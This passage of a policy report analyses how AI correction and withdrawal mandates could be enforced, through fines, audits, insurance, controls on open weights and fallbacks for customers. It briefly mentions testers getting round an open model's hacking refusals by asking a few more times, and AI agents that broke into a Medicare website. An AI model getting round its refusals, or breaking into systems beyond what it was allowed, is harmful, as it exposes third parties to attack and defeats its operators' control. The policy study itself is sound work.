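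A standards body could reduce this risk by having developers run the drills and report their times and blocking rates for the first year, without having to meet a limit. The regulator would then set limits based on those results and revise them each year, while the test method stayed the same. Developers would have a reason to perform badly in the first year to get an easier target, so the regulator should base the limits on the best results rather than the average.

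## Inspections, penalties and rewards

A legal duty changes a company's behaviour when breaking it costs more than it saves. Suppose a regulator catches a violation with probability q and then imposes a penalty P. A company that considers only its own finances complies when

q × P > the saving from not complying.

How much a company saves by breaking the law depends on what the law requires. In the earlier example, preparing corrections cost a developer $40m a year and reduced its own expected losses by $20m a year, so staying unprepared saved it $20m a year. Keeping a popular model on sale after an order to withdraw it could save the developer that much in a day. A fine large enough to make companies prepare may therefore be far too small to make one withdraw a profitable product.

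### Fines measured against revenue

Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65bn by the end of July 2026, according to a source cited by Reuters in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026). That is about $178m a day. The table compares the maximum fines with this revenue.

| Law | Maximum fine | Compared with $65bn a year |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1m per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
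| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one | 8 minutes, then 24 minutes |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), ordinary violation | $2m a day | 1% of each day's revenue |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed), violation connected to an order | $20m a day | 11% of each day's revenue |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $1.95bn, or 11 days of revenue |

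The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses a request to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is based on turnover in the previous financial year, which helps fast-growing companies. A developer that earned $10bn last year and now earns $178m a day would face a maximum of $300m, which is 3% of last year's turnover but less than two days of current revenue.

Actual fines could be much lower. Under the draft AI Kill Switch Act in the U.S. Congress, the Secretary of Homeland Security must offer a company a hearing before fining it, and must consider its past violations, its good-faith efforts to comply and whether it disclosed the violation itself. In Illinois, New York and California, only the state's attorney general can seek the fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes, so enforcement depends on how much attention that office gives to AI.

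The federal fine looks much larger when compared with the cost of preparation. A company that went a whole year without the required shutdown capability could owe $730m. If staying unprepared saved it $20m, even a 3% chance of paying the full amount would make preparation cheaper. If the Secretary fined it for only 30 days, or $60m, the chance would have to exceed 33%.

Even if California were certain to catch the company, its fines would exceed the $20m only if it found more than 20 violations a year. Illinois would need to find eight. Neither state requires developers to have a working rollback, so a developer could keep all its promises and still be unprepared.

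### When paying is cheaper than withdrawing

A company can't easily hide that it is defying a shutdown order, because its customers can see that the model still answers. The chance of getting caught is therefore close to 100%, and deterrence depends mostly on the size of the penalty.

Suppose a model earns its developer $50m a day, net of the running costs that switching it off would save. Obeying an order to withdraw the model would cost $50m a day, while defying it would cost at most $20m in fines, so a company that considered only the fine would pay it. If a tested fallback preserved 70% of that income, withdrawal would cost $15m a day, and obeying would be cheaper than paying the maximum fine. Requiring companies to build fallbacks could therefore make the same fine more effective.

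The European fine of $1.95bn does not increase with each day of non-compliance. If a company lost $50m in income for each day of a withdrawal, the fine would equal 39 days of losses. A company that expected a longer withdrawal would save money by paying the fine instead, if the Commission took no other action.

In practice, a company would have more to fear than the fine:

- **Injunctions.** The US draft lets the Attorney General sue for "appropriate relief", which could include a court order to stop. A judge can keep raising the penalties for contempt until the company obeys, and can jail executives who refuse.
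- **Liability.** If someone is hurt after the company has ignored an official warning, the victim will find it much easier to prove carelessness.
- **Loss of market access.** A government could bar the company's other products or stop buying from it.

Anthropic obeyed the June export order within hours, under threat of criminal penalties, even though this took its two best products offline.

Illinois also puts a condition on market access. From 2027, a large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and three contacts for official inquiries. The fine for operating without one is $1,000 a day, which a company with Anthropic's revenue earns in half a second, so a court order enforcing the ban would matter far more.

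None of these threats does much about a missing rollback that nobody outside the company knows about. For that, somebody has to look.

### What Illinois auditors will examine

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Much of the act follows the California and New York laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies the audit requirement as a difference. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act passed the state Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

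The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the safety framework. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

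The law requires an audit of compliance with its section on frameworks and transparency reports, which includes the duty to follow the company's own framework, but it does not require the auditor to test a correction. If the framework commits the company to a rollback drill every quarter, the auditor should ask for the records, and a diligent auditor might also watch a drill. If it commits the company only to an appropriate response, the auditor has no schedule or deadline to check against.

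Cooley (2026), another law firm, sees the audits as a shift towards making companies show that their processes are "actually operating as intended". This is an improvement for processes that a company has written down. But it also gives companies more reason to write vaguely, because an auditor can now catch them breaking a specific promise.

The audit may also miss late incident reports, because the duty to report an incident within 72 hours is in a different section of the law from the one the auditor checks. The legislators may have meant the audit to cover this duty, since the law accepts a federal audit as a substitute only if that audit covers incident reporting.

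Developers choose and pay their own auditors. The law forbids either side from having a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but an auditor who hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The supply of auditors is also a problem. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the AI safety community has about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

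Employees may find out more than auditors. Illinois protects staff who handle the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. These staff are the most likely to know that a rollback tool has never worked. However, an engineer who reports a missing tool might not be reporting a violation if the framework never mentioned the tool.

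### California's registry and verifiers

Governor Newsom signed two California bills on auditing on the same day in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. One of them, AB 1405, regulates auditors. It requires the state to set up a public registry by 1 January 2029, and from then on nobody may sell or conduct a covered AI audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules.

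Legislators weakened one of the independence rules. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore audit it leniently and apply for a job as soon as the audit ends.

The other bill, SB 813, lets the state designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), developers don't have to hire one or undergo an audit to operate in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the scheme a "voluntary flexible framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

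| Check | Who must undergo it | What it covers | Does it test a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual audit under SB 315 (Illinois) | Large frontier developers, from 2028 | Compliance with the developer's own framework, and internal controls | Only if the framework promises something testable |
| Auditor registry under AB 1405 (California) | Auditors, from 2029 | The auditor's registration, independence and conduct | No |
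| Verification under SB 813 (California) | Nobody | Risks of an AI system, by methods the verifier proposes | Possibly, but the law does not require it |
| Verification under the AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A company that has received an order | Whether the company carried out the order | Yes, but only in an emergency |

The federal bill comes closest to testing a correction, but the test would come at the worst time to discover that the correction does not work. The Secretary could investigate earlier, but the draft does not require it. A simple amendment to the Illinois law would do more by having the auditor witness one unannounced drill a year and include the result in the public summary.

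### Do reporting rules discourage looking?

As the Medicare case suggested, a reporting deadline that starts at discovery can discourage a company from looking for incidents. The AI Kill Switch Act and the Illinois law both have this weakness.

Suppose a developer suspects that its agents broke into somebody's website last month. Searching the logs and reporting what it finds would cost $5m in staff time, investigations and bad publicity. If it does nothing, there is a 10% chance that an outsider discovers the break-in, which would cost the company $30m. The expected cost of doing nothing is therefore $3m, so the company has a financial incentive not to look.

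A regulator could reverse this result by making reports cheaper. If a report cost $2m, the company would be better off looking. Confidentiality lowers the cost, and both the federal draft and the Illinois law exempt incident reports from freedom-of-information requests. The federal draft also directs the Secretary to consider voluntary disclosure of a violation when setting a fine. Illinois raises the chance of outside discovery by letting members of the public report incidents. If that chance rose to 20%, the expected cost of not looking would be $6m, and the company would look even at the original cost of a report.

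The federal draft's 30-day grace period for technical defects gives companies less reason to test their switches, because it applies whether they find a defect in a drill or during a disaster. They would have more reason to test if the grace period covered only defects they found by testing.

Rewards for honesty may still not be enough, because a developer that expects to find nothing will not pay to search. A law could require regular reviews of past agent runs, like the one in which OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. Auditors could then run detection software on a random sample of old logs and compare the results with what the company reported.

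### Safe harbours and government contracts

SB 813 began as a safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal claims if it meets a particular standard. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described the early version as providing "civil immunity" for harm caused by models that a private body had certified. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a weaker protection, a presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut.

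Legislators later removed this protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a qualifying audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

A safe harbour is worth no more to a developer than the liability it removes. In the earlier example, the developer expected to lose $20m a year from lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its systems. Immunity would cover only the lawsuits, so it would be worth less than $20m, while preparation cost $40m. If the preparation worked, it would also prevent most of the lawsuits, making immunity worth even less.

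The result is worse if a company can qualify for reduced liability with paperwork alone. A developer would pay $1m for a certificate that removed most of its liability, and would then have less reason to spend anything on a working rollback.

A narrower safe harbour could protect a developer from customers' claims over an outage if it withdrew the model because of a documented danger. This would make withdrawal cheaper without reducing the developer's liability for harm to the public. A company might abuse the protection by calling the retirement of an unprofitable product a safety measure, so developers should have to show a regulator the evidence behind a withdrawal.

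Governments can also reward preparation by favouring prepared suppliers when awarding contracts. If failing a rollback test would lose a developer $40m a year in profit from government contracts, avoiding that loss would justify the whole cost of preparation in the example. But this won't influence a company that sells little to the government. It also fails if officials waive the test to get the most capable model, or if no supplier passes. Officials could also use the preference to reward political obedience instead of safety, a risk made more plausible by the Trump administration's earlier blacklisting of Anthropic over limits on military use.

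### Insurance and a shared fund

Liability insurance could give a developer a reason to prepare every year, before any incident. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster has good reason to inspect the developer's correction tools and offer a discount if they work.

Voluntary insurance has the same limit as a safe harbour. A company with $1bn of assets has little reason to buy cover for $10bn of harm that it could not pay for. Compulsory cover could change this. Suppose a law required $5bn of cover and the chance of a serious incident was 2% a year. An insurer would need to charge an unprepared developer at least $100m a year. If preparation halved the expected loss, the insurer could offer a $50m discount, which is more than the preparation would cost.

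But nobody knows whether the chance is 2% or 0.02%, so insurers might charge far too much or refuse cover. A flaw shared by several models could also bring claims from several developers at once. An insurer that relied on questionnaires would give the discount for good paperwork, even if the developer was poorly prepared.

Insurance could cover the revenue a developer loses by withdrawing a model. This would make withdrawal less costly, but an insured developer might take more risks with its next release. Insurers usually limit this problem by making the policyholder bear part of the loss.

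Developers could also share withdrawal losses through a mutual fund, which would take money from companies that keep selling a flawed model and give it to rivals that withdraw theirs. In the earlier example, correcting the flaw alone cost a company $15m more than leaving it, so a transfer of $16m would make both companies prefer to correct it. Because both would correct it, no money would change hands. The transfer would work like the penalty described earlier, except that the company that acted would receive the money.

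A company that expects to gain customers when its rivals withdraw their models would not voluntarily join a scheme that compensates them for lost revenue, so membership would probably have to be compulsory. Members would argue about how much revenue each withdrawal cost and whether a rival's model had the same flaw. If they all withdrew their models at once, nobody would be left to pay. A fund built from regular contributions could cover that case, but it would also compensate companies for their own careless releases. Competition authorities would have reason to watch any arrangement in which rivals discuss taking products off the market together.

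Contracts offer a simpler way to share the cost of a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that individual subscribers could receive credits for lost service and business customers could receive money for their losses. Agreeing on compensation before release avoids having to negotiate it during an emergency, but the amounts have to be low enough that the developer can still afford a withdrawal.

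### Do these duties favour large firms?

Fixed costs and fixed fines both take a larger share of revenue from smaller companies. Preparation at $40m a year would take 8% of the revenue of a developer earning $500m, the threshold in the federal draft, but 0.06% of Anthropic's. The maximum ordinary fine of $2m a day is 1% of Anthropic's daily revenue, but it would exceed the smaller developer's daily revenue of about $1.4m.

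The revenue threshold protects start-ups from this, but not companies that have just crossed it. The draft also directs the Secretary to consider the burden on small businesses when updating the definitions. Fines that rise with revenue, as in the EU, would be fairer to companies just above the threshold and more likely to influence the largest developers. Auditors could also accept shared tools, such as a cloud provider's tested system for blocking accounts, so developers do not each have to build their own.

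Exempting small developers altogether would protect competition better but leave a gap in safety, because a company with $400m in revenue can release a model as dangerous as a larger rival's. Legislators could reduce the gap by requiring every frontier developer to have a basic switch and only larger ones to run the expensive drills.

### The false baseline objection

Adam Thierer, the critic of the AI Kill Switch Act quoted earlier, also warns in Reason that companies would do only what the government requires "as opposed to competing on safety", and that this would create "a sort of false baseline of safety".

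A legal limit on rollback time could lead some developers to become slower. Suppose four developers can roll back a model in 1, 4, 12 and 48 hours, and a new law sets the limit at 12. The slowest would have to improve, but the two fastest might let their tools deteriorate to save money. If all four ended up at 12 hours, the simple average would fall from about 16 hours to 12. But if the two fastest each served 40% of users and the others 10% each, the average weighted by users would rise from 8 hours to 12. The risk is therefore most serious when the best-prepared companies also have the most users.

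The argument that a legal minimum would lower developers' ambitions also assumes that they now compete on how well they can correct their models, and there is little sign of this. Customers can rarely compare rollback times, because few companies publish them. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause development because of competition, not because of a legal minimum for corrections, since no US law set one at the time. If most developers are below a sensible minimum, the benefit of raising them to it outweighs the risk that the best developers will do less.

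Thierer's point applies more strongly to a certificate that shows only a pass. If every supplier has the same certificate, a buyer has no reason to pay more for a supplier that can roll back in an hour. Regulators could avoid this by publishing each company's drill times and blocking rates, so that developers could still advertise better results than their rivals.

A California Assembly analysis describes a draft of SB 813 that had minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded them. The enacted law has no such tiers. Customers and insurers could reward developers whose systems met a higher tier, but the tier would achieve little if nobody asked for it.

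The minimum standard can also become stricter. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary to reissue the rule every year, so a 12-hour limit could be cut to six hours once several developers had shown they could meet the shorter limit. Companies might then hide how fast they were to avoid a stricter limit. Unannounced drills would make this harder, and letting a company that beats the limit keep its current target for a few years would give it less reason to hide its speed.

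## Models out of reach and customers who depend on a model

A developer cannot withdraw a copy of its model that somebody else controls, even under threat of a fine. Even when the developer controls every copy, withdrawing the model can harm customers who rely on it. Carefully drafted rules can reduce both problems but not eliminate them.

### Copies the developer cannot withdraw

A partner company may run its own copy of a model under a contract, for example to sell it through a cloud service. If the contract doesn't mention corrections, the partner can go on selling a model that the developer has withdrawn. This gap is fairly easy to close, because the law can usually apply to both companies. A regulator could bar developers from sharing a model's weights without the contract clause that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, and could require partners to meet the same time limits and run the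 same drills as developers.

No such agreement is possible with someone who steals a model. Attackers may copy the weights, or approximate the model by collecting its answers. The developer can still withdraw its own copies, but the stolen one will keep working, so the only real protection is better security before the theft.

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up control of the model. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor users, ban them, improve safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests before release, but users can often undo this. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused the institute's hacking tasks, and testers got past the refusals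 by asking a few more times.

### How long a withdrawal keeps a capability scarce

Withdrawing a closed model protects the public only until an open-weight model can do the same things. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap on Epoch's index of general capability was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

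If open models lag a developer's model by L months and the developer withdraws that model w months after release, the withdrawal keeps the capability scarce for at most L − w months. The table shows this maximum for lags of four and seven months. Seven months is the top of the range that both Epoch and AISI give for the lag in hacking.

| Time from release to withdrawal | Scarcity left if the lag is four months | Scarcity left if the lag is seven months |
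|---|---|---|
| Three days (as with Fable 5 in June) | Almost four months | Almost seven months |
| Two months | Two months | Five months |
| Four months | None | Three months |
| Six months | None | One month |

A rival's closed model could make the real period shorter, since it may offer the same capability the next day.

The length of the lag is uncertain. The analysis *how far behind are open models* suggests that it is almost twice as long as public tests indicate, or nearer eight months. However, private testers often run open models through outside hosts, whose poorer performance may exaggerate the gap. Interconnects adds that standard tests use simple set-ups, without the coding tools that models are trained to use.

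It is also unclear whether the gap between open and closed models is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025, so the general gap had grown slightly by May. For hacking, AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI warns that this does not show how soon open models will match the unusually large jump that two closed models made in April 2026.

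Keeping a capability scarce for a few months helps most when defenders can use the time. In October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack. A software company that had been warned of this months earlier could have shortened the time between publishing a fix and delivering it. Four months would help much less against a new pathogen, because stockpiling vaccines usually takes longer. Officials who order a withdrawal should therefore start the defensive work on the same day.

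### Should the riskiest models stay under the developer's control?

A developer that keeps a model behind its own interface can publish the weights later if its fears prove exaggerated, but it can never take back weights it has published. This is a strong argument for requiring controlled access to models that could help cause mass casualties.

Open release also has benefits that such a rule would remove. Organisations can run an open model without sending private data to its developer, and researchers can study its internal workings. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself during OpenAI's breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls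 this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Papadatos is right about the hospital, but his point supports keeping only the most dangerous capabilities closed. GLM-5.2 was useful to Hugging Face even though CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed US models. Anthropic and Nvidia oppose blanket bans on open-weight models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026).

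Developers could keep their newest models closed and publish less risky ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes that US companies release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. In return, the companies would get protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security.

Two Chinese developers have adopted their own limits. Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). DeepSeek announced a broader policy on 3 December (Liu, *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, 2026). It will test open-weight models without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters do not come with the weights. If a model matches or exceeds the strongest open-weight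 model in a risk area such as hacking or biological weapons, an internal committee must approve publication.

Comparing a new model with existing open models makes sense because publishing a weaker one adds little danger. But the baseline rises whenever any developer publishes a stronger model, so the least cautious company effectively sets the standard for everyone. A legal rule should also include a fixed test, such as whether the model gives a novice meaningful help with a pathogen.

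### What cloud providers can do instead

The company that owns the computers can sometimes stop a model that its developer no longer controls, as in the UK proposal on data centres. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most AI deployments run on large clusters owned by cloud providers. A provider knows who pays the bill and how much computing power they use. It could check the identity of anyone who rents, for example, more than 1,000 chips for three months, and cut off a customer when the police ask. The same approach already works against websites that sell illegal drugs, because the host can switch off their servers even though the operators may be anonymous.

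How much a provider knows about its customers' models depends on the service it sells. Together AI and Fireworks offer open-weight models as a ready-made service, so they know which model a customer is using and could quickly remove a dangerous one from their catalogue. A provider that only rents out machines may not know whether a customer is running a chatbot or a weather forecast, and would probably have to inspect private data to find out. If investigators start from an attack, they first have to trace it to the right provider.

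A threshold of 1,000 chips would also miss small groups of criminals, because one server with eight chips can run many large open-weight models. Criminals could rent machines abroad or buy their own. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer match frontier models within a year. If both of its estimates hold, cloud providers have the most influence from about four months to about a year after a capability first appears. An open model matches the capability at the start of that period, and by the end people no longer need to rent a server to run one.

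### Should rules apply to models or to companies?

Most of the laws discussed earlier decide whom they cover by the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI law should instead apply to large developers, identified for example by their yearly spending on AI research. Their first main reason is that a test based on training misses the software around a model and the computing power used to run it, on which a system's abilities increasingly depend. The second is that any threshold for models may soon be out of date.

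Epoch's data supports their criticism. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations. This is below even the EU's threshold of 10^25, yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's index, compared with 150 for GPT-5.

Preparation for corrections also depends mostly on the company, because the same on-call staff, monitoring tools and list of running copies serve every model a developer has, including unreleased ones. A duty placed on the company would cover a new model from its first day and avoid the arguments over each model's revenue that the AI Kill Switch Act invites.

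A spending test can miss a frugal company, and a stolen model may be run by someone who has never developed AI. The duty to prepare corrections should therefore apply to companies, while an emergency power to stop a model should cover whoever is running it. Ball and Ramakrishnan's position allows this combination, since they want to de-emphasise rules about models, not abolish them.

Neither approach solves the problem of developers abroad. If a foreign company sells access to its model, a government can threaten to exclude it from the market. If the company publishes the weights, the government can act only against the people and cloud providers within its reach. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. A national rule can delay but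 not reliably prevent the spread of a dangerous capability.

### One correction and three customers

Suppose a developer finds that a simple trick makes its newest model write malware. Within an hour it moves every customer to the previous model, which accepts only a quarter as much text at once. The figures below are invented.

A fallback that fails without warning can be more dangerous than a complete outage. Suppose a hospital uses the model to summarise patients' records for its emergency doctors, and many records are too long for the fallback. If the software reports an error, the doctors have to read those records themselves. Spending six extra minutes on each of 200 patients adds 20 hours of work a day, so patients wait longer. If the software cuts off the end of a record without telling anyone, a doctor may miss a penicillin allergy.

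A bank uses the model to screen 100,000 payments a day for fraud. The new model flagged 1,000 of them a day, but the old one, which is now back in use, flags 3,000. The bank's staff can review only 1,500 a day, so after three days there is a backlog of 4,500 payments, both legitimate and fraudulent. The bank could relax its criteria for flagging payments, but then more fraud would get through.

A software company that sells an assistant built on the model suffers mostly financial losses, because it has to give refunds and repair its product. Its customers may be harmed too, without the developer knowing who they are. If the company sells the assistant to a clinic, the developer's records list only the software company, so nobody thinks to warn the clinic.

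None of the three customers needed malware, so a filter that blocked only the dangerous requests would have spared them. Developers that build narrow corrections therefore protect their customers as well as the public.

### Fallbacks, allowlists and notice

Testing the hospital's software with the older model would have revealed the problem. Other fallbacks have weaknesses too. A rival's model may have the same flaw, and staff lose skills they no longer use.

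An open-weight model on a customer's own servers is useful as a fallback because its developer cannot withdraw it. AISI lists this among the benefits of open weights, and Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) reports that some organisations adopt open models partly to depend less on a few suppliers. However, the same lack of developer control prevents the developer from enforcing a correction.

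For some uses, no fallback is good enough. O'Brien and colleagues warn that it may be safer to limit AI's role from the start, and give the decision to launch a nuclear weapon as an example.

An allowlist would have let the hospital and the bank keep the new model while the developer fixed the malware problem. This works when the danger comes from other users, but if the model itself had started inventing drug doses, the hospital should have lost access first. The list should also name particular uses, because a hospital's emergency department needs priority over its marketing team.

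Developers can announce a planned retirement months ahead, but in an emergency they may have only minutes to warn customers. O'Brien and colleagues note that the legal requirements for notice are unclear. An automatic signal would let the hospital's software switch to its fallback before anyone had read an email. The notice should explain what will stop working, without describing the flaw in enough detail for others to exploit it.

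### Who should prepare and who should pay

The developer should keep the earlier version running, let customers test it and tell them how it differs. The hospital must write its own procedure for a night without the model, because only it knows who would do the work. The regulators that already supervise hospitals and banks are best placed to check those plans. EU law already requires banks to have exit strategies for technology that supports critical functions, so regulators could apply the same idea to the emergency withdrawal of a model. Software companies often have no such regulator, so the developer's contract with them should require them to pass on warnings and identify safety-critical customers.

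Contracts alone are not enough. O'Brien and colleagues point out that customers may agree to maintain a backup and then build an inadequate one, in which case the contract protects the developer from a lawsuit but doesn't help the patient.

The compensation agreed before release has to be affordable for the developer, but high enough that the developer prefers a narrow correction. Customers should pay for their own fallbacks and drills.

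The case for a mandate should take these costs into account. Suppose 1,000 critical customers each spend $20,000 a year, or $20m in total. If this is added to the $40m that preparation cost the developer in the earlier example, preparation is worthwhile for society only when the yearly chance of an incident is at least 0.6%, up from 0.4%.

### Does dependence make corrections harder over time?

O'Brien and colleagues predict that dependence will get worse as more people use models for more sensitive work, and that customers, shareholders and possibly regulators will then resist corrections.

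One product retirement suggests that customers' dependence on a model can make it harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, almost 15 months after releasing it. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, after most users had switched to other models. But the first removal was a commercial decision, and OpenAI might have kept the model offline despite the protests if the model had been helping people make weapons.

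Governments can depend on a model too. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, he allowed the Defense Department and others up to six months to phase them out. Even an administration that wanted to punish a supplier could not stop using its products immediately. In June, the same administration cut off access to Fable 5 within hours, but the model was only three days old, so few organisations could have built much around it.

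The voluntary training pauses, which left customers' models running, also fit this pattern. Liu reports that Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards.

These cases differ in too many ways to prove that dependence caused the different outcomes. The prediction also leaves out how quickly developers replace their models. Many customers move to a new version within months, so they can come to depend less on a particular model even as they depend more on its developer. Rolling back to a recent version may therefore stay manageable, while a flaw in all of a developer's models would become much harder to correct.

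Regulators can act before they know how strongly customers' dependence on a model deters officials from withdrawing it. A hospital can build and test a fallback more cheaply when it first installs a model than after years of organising its work around it. Requiring this at installation would also give officials less reason to hesitate if they later needed to withdraw the model.

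## What mandates did to adoption in other industries

There is no record yet of how a correction mandate affects AI developers. But legislators have required emergency controls in other industries, and some of those rules are old enough that we can judge their effect by comparing the controls companies had before and after, with some allowance for whatever else changed.

### Smartphone kill switches

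A smartphone kill switch lets the owner of a stolen phone remotely lock it and erase its data, which leaves the thief with little to sell. In the early 2010s, few phones had a lock that survived a factory reset. Makers had mixed incentives to add one because customers wanted protection, but theft victims usually bought another phone. Fortune's *Smartphone thieves meet California's kill switch* (2014) reports that San Francisco's district attorney, George Gascón, publicly criticised the industry for weak security after phone theft became epidemic in his city.

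The wireless industry opposed state mandates for deactivation technology on phones. Its trade association pointed to a voluntary agreement under which the largest providers would make the technology a standard option on new phones by 2015, according to Land Line (2014), a magazine for truck drivers. Mark Leno, the state senator behind California's bill, replied that the technology had to be the default rather than just an option.

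Minnesota was the first state to pass a smartphone kill-switch law, in May 2014, but almost any phone that can install an app would comply. The law required only that a phone have "preloaded antitheft functionality" or be able to download it, according to the text quoted in MPR News' *Will the “kill switch” cellphone law help Minnesotans?* (2014).

California's law, which the governor signed that August, was stricter. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 962* (2014) covers smartphones made from 1 July 2015 and sold in the state. According to ISRI (2014), a trade association of scrap recyclers that follows theft laws, the phone has to prompt its owner to enable the lock during the first set-up. The owner can decline, so Fortune's description of the feature as turned on automatically is less exact.

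Prompting owners to turn on a lock, instead of leaving them to download one, could change whether phone theft pays. Suppose an unlocked stolen phone sells for $200, a locked one sells for $20 in parts, and thieves want at least $80 on average for the risk they take. If a share *a* of phones has the lock, the average stolen phone brings in 200 − 180*a* dollars. At 30%, that is $146, and theft still pays. It stops paying once the share passes two-thirds. Beyond that point even owners who declined the prompt are safer, because thieves can't tell which phones will lock. An app that owners have to find for themselves is unlikely to reach two-thirds of them.

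The argument assumes that thieves cannot tell which phones are protected. If only one brand has the lock, thieves can steal other brands instead, so a rule that covers every maker deters more theft than one maker adopting the same lock.

A phone that met California's kill-switch law also met Minnesota's, so one design could satisfy both states. Opponents had warned that a different law in each state would stifle innovation (The Christian Science Monitor, *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*). Apple and Google later built kill switches into the ordinary set-up of phones sold everywhere. California's law probably contributed to this, because the state is a large market and a separate model for it would have been expensive.

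It is difficult to say how much the mandates reduced phone theft. Apple had introduced its lock in September 2013, before either state acted. In early 2015, officials in New York, San Francisco and London reported that iPhone thefts had fallen since then. California's rule did not apply until that July, so the fall is some evidence that the lock deterred thieves but almost no evidence that the mandate did. Even the lock's effect is uncertain, because policing and the market for used phones were also changing.

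The threat of a law may have sped adoption before any law took effect. Prosecutors were publicly pressing phone makers in 2013, and the industry announced its voluntary agreement while state bills were pending. Isolating the effect of California's mandate would require comparing makers that still had no default lock in mid-2015 with those that already had one. The technology spread quickly, but without that comparison, the evidence that the mandate caused the spread is weak.

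The laws also raised the question of whether a kill switch should be reversible, which applies to AI too. According to The Christian Science Monitor, campaigners wanted a "hard" kill switch, while Minnesota's law and a federal bill provided for a "soft" one that the rightful owner could undo. California required the lock to be reversible. People are more willing to enable a control, and to use it on weak evidence, when they can reverse a mistake.

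### Knight Capital and the market access rule

Stock trading is a closer parallel because the controls had to stop software. In November 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, for brokers who connect directly to exchanges. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, with few checks. The rule required controls that block erroneous orders and orders above pre-set credit and capital limits. Brokers also had to describe their controls in writing, review them every year and have the chief executive certify that the controls complied. Most of these requirements applied from July 2011.

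About a year later, Knight Capital, whose trades made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, lost more than $460m in one morning. This account follows the SEC's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

In July 2012 Knight was updating its order router, the program that splits a customer's order into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The new code reused a marker that had once activated an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but had left it on its servers. In 2005 it had also moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, without retesting the function. When copying the new code in 2012, a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

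When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the marker activated Power Peg on the eighth server. Without its counter, the function kept sending orders for shares that Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $6.65bn in unwanted positions, counting both shares bought and shares sold short.

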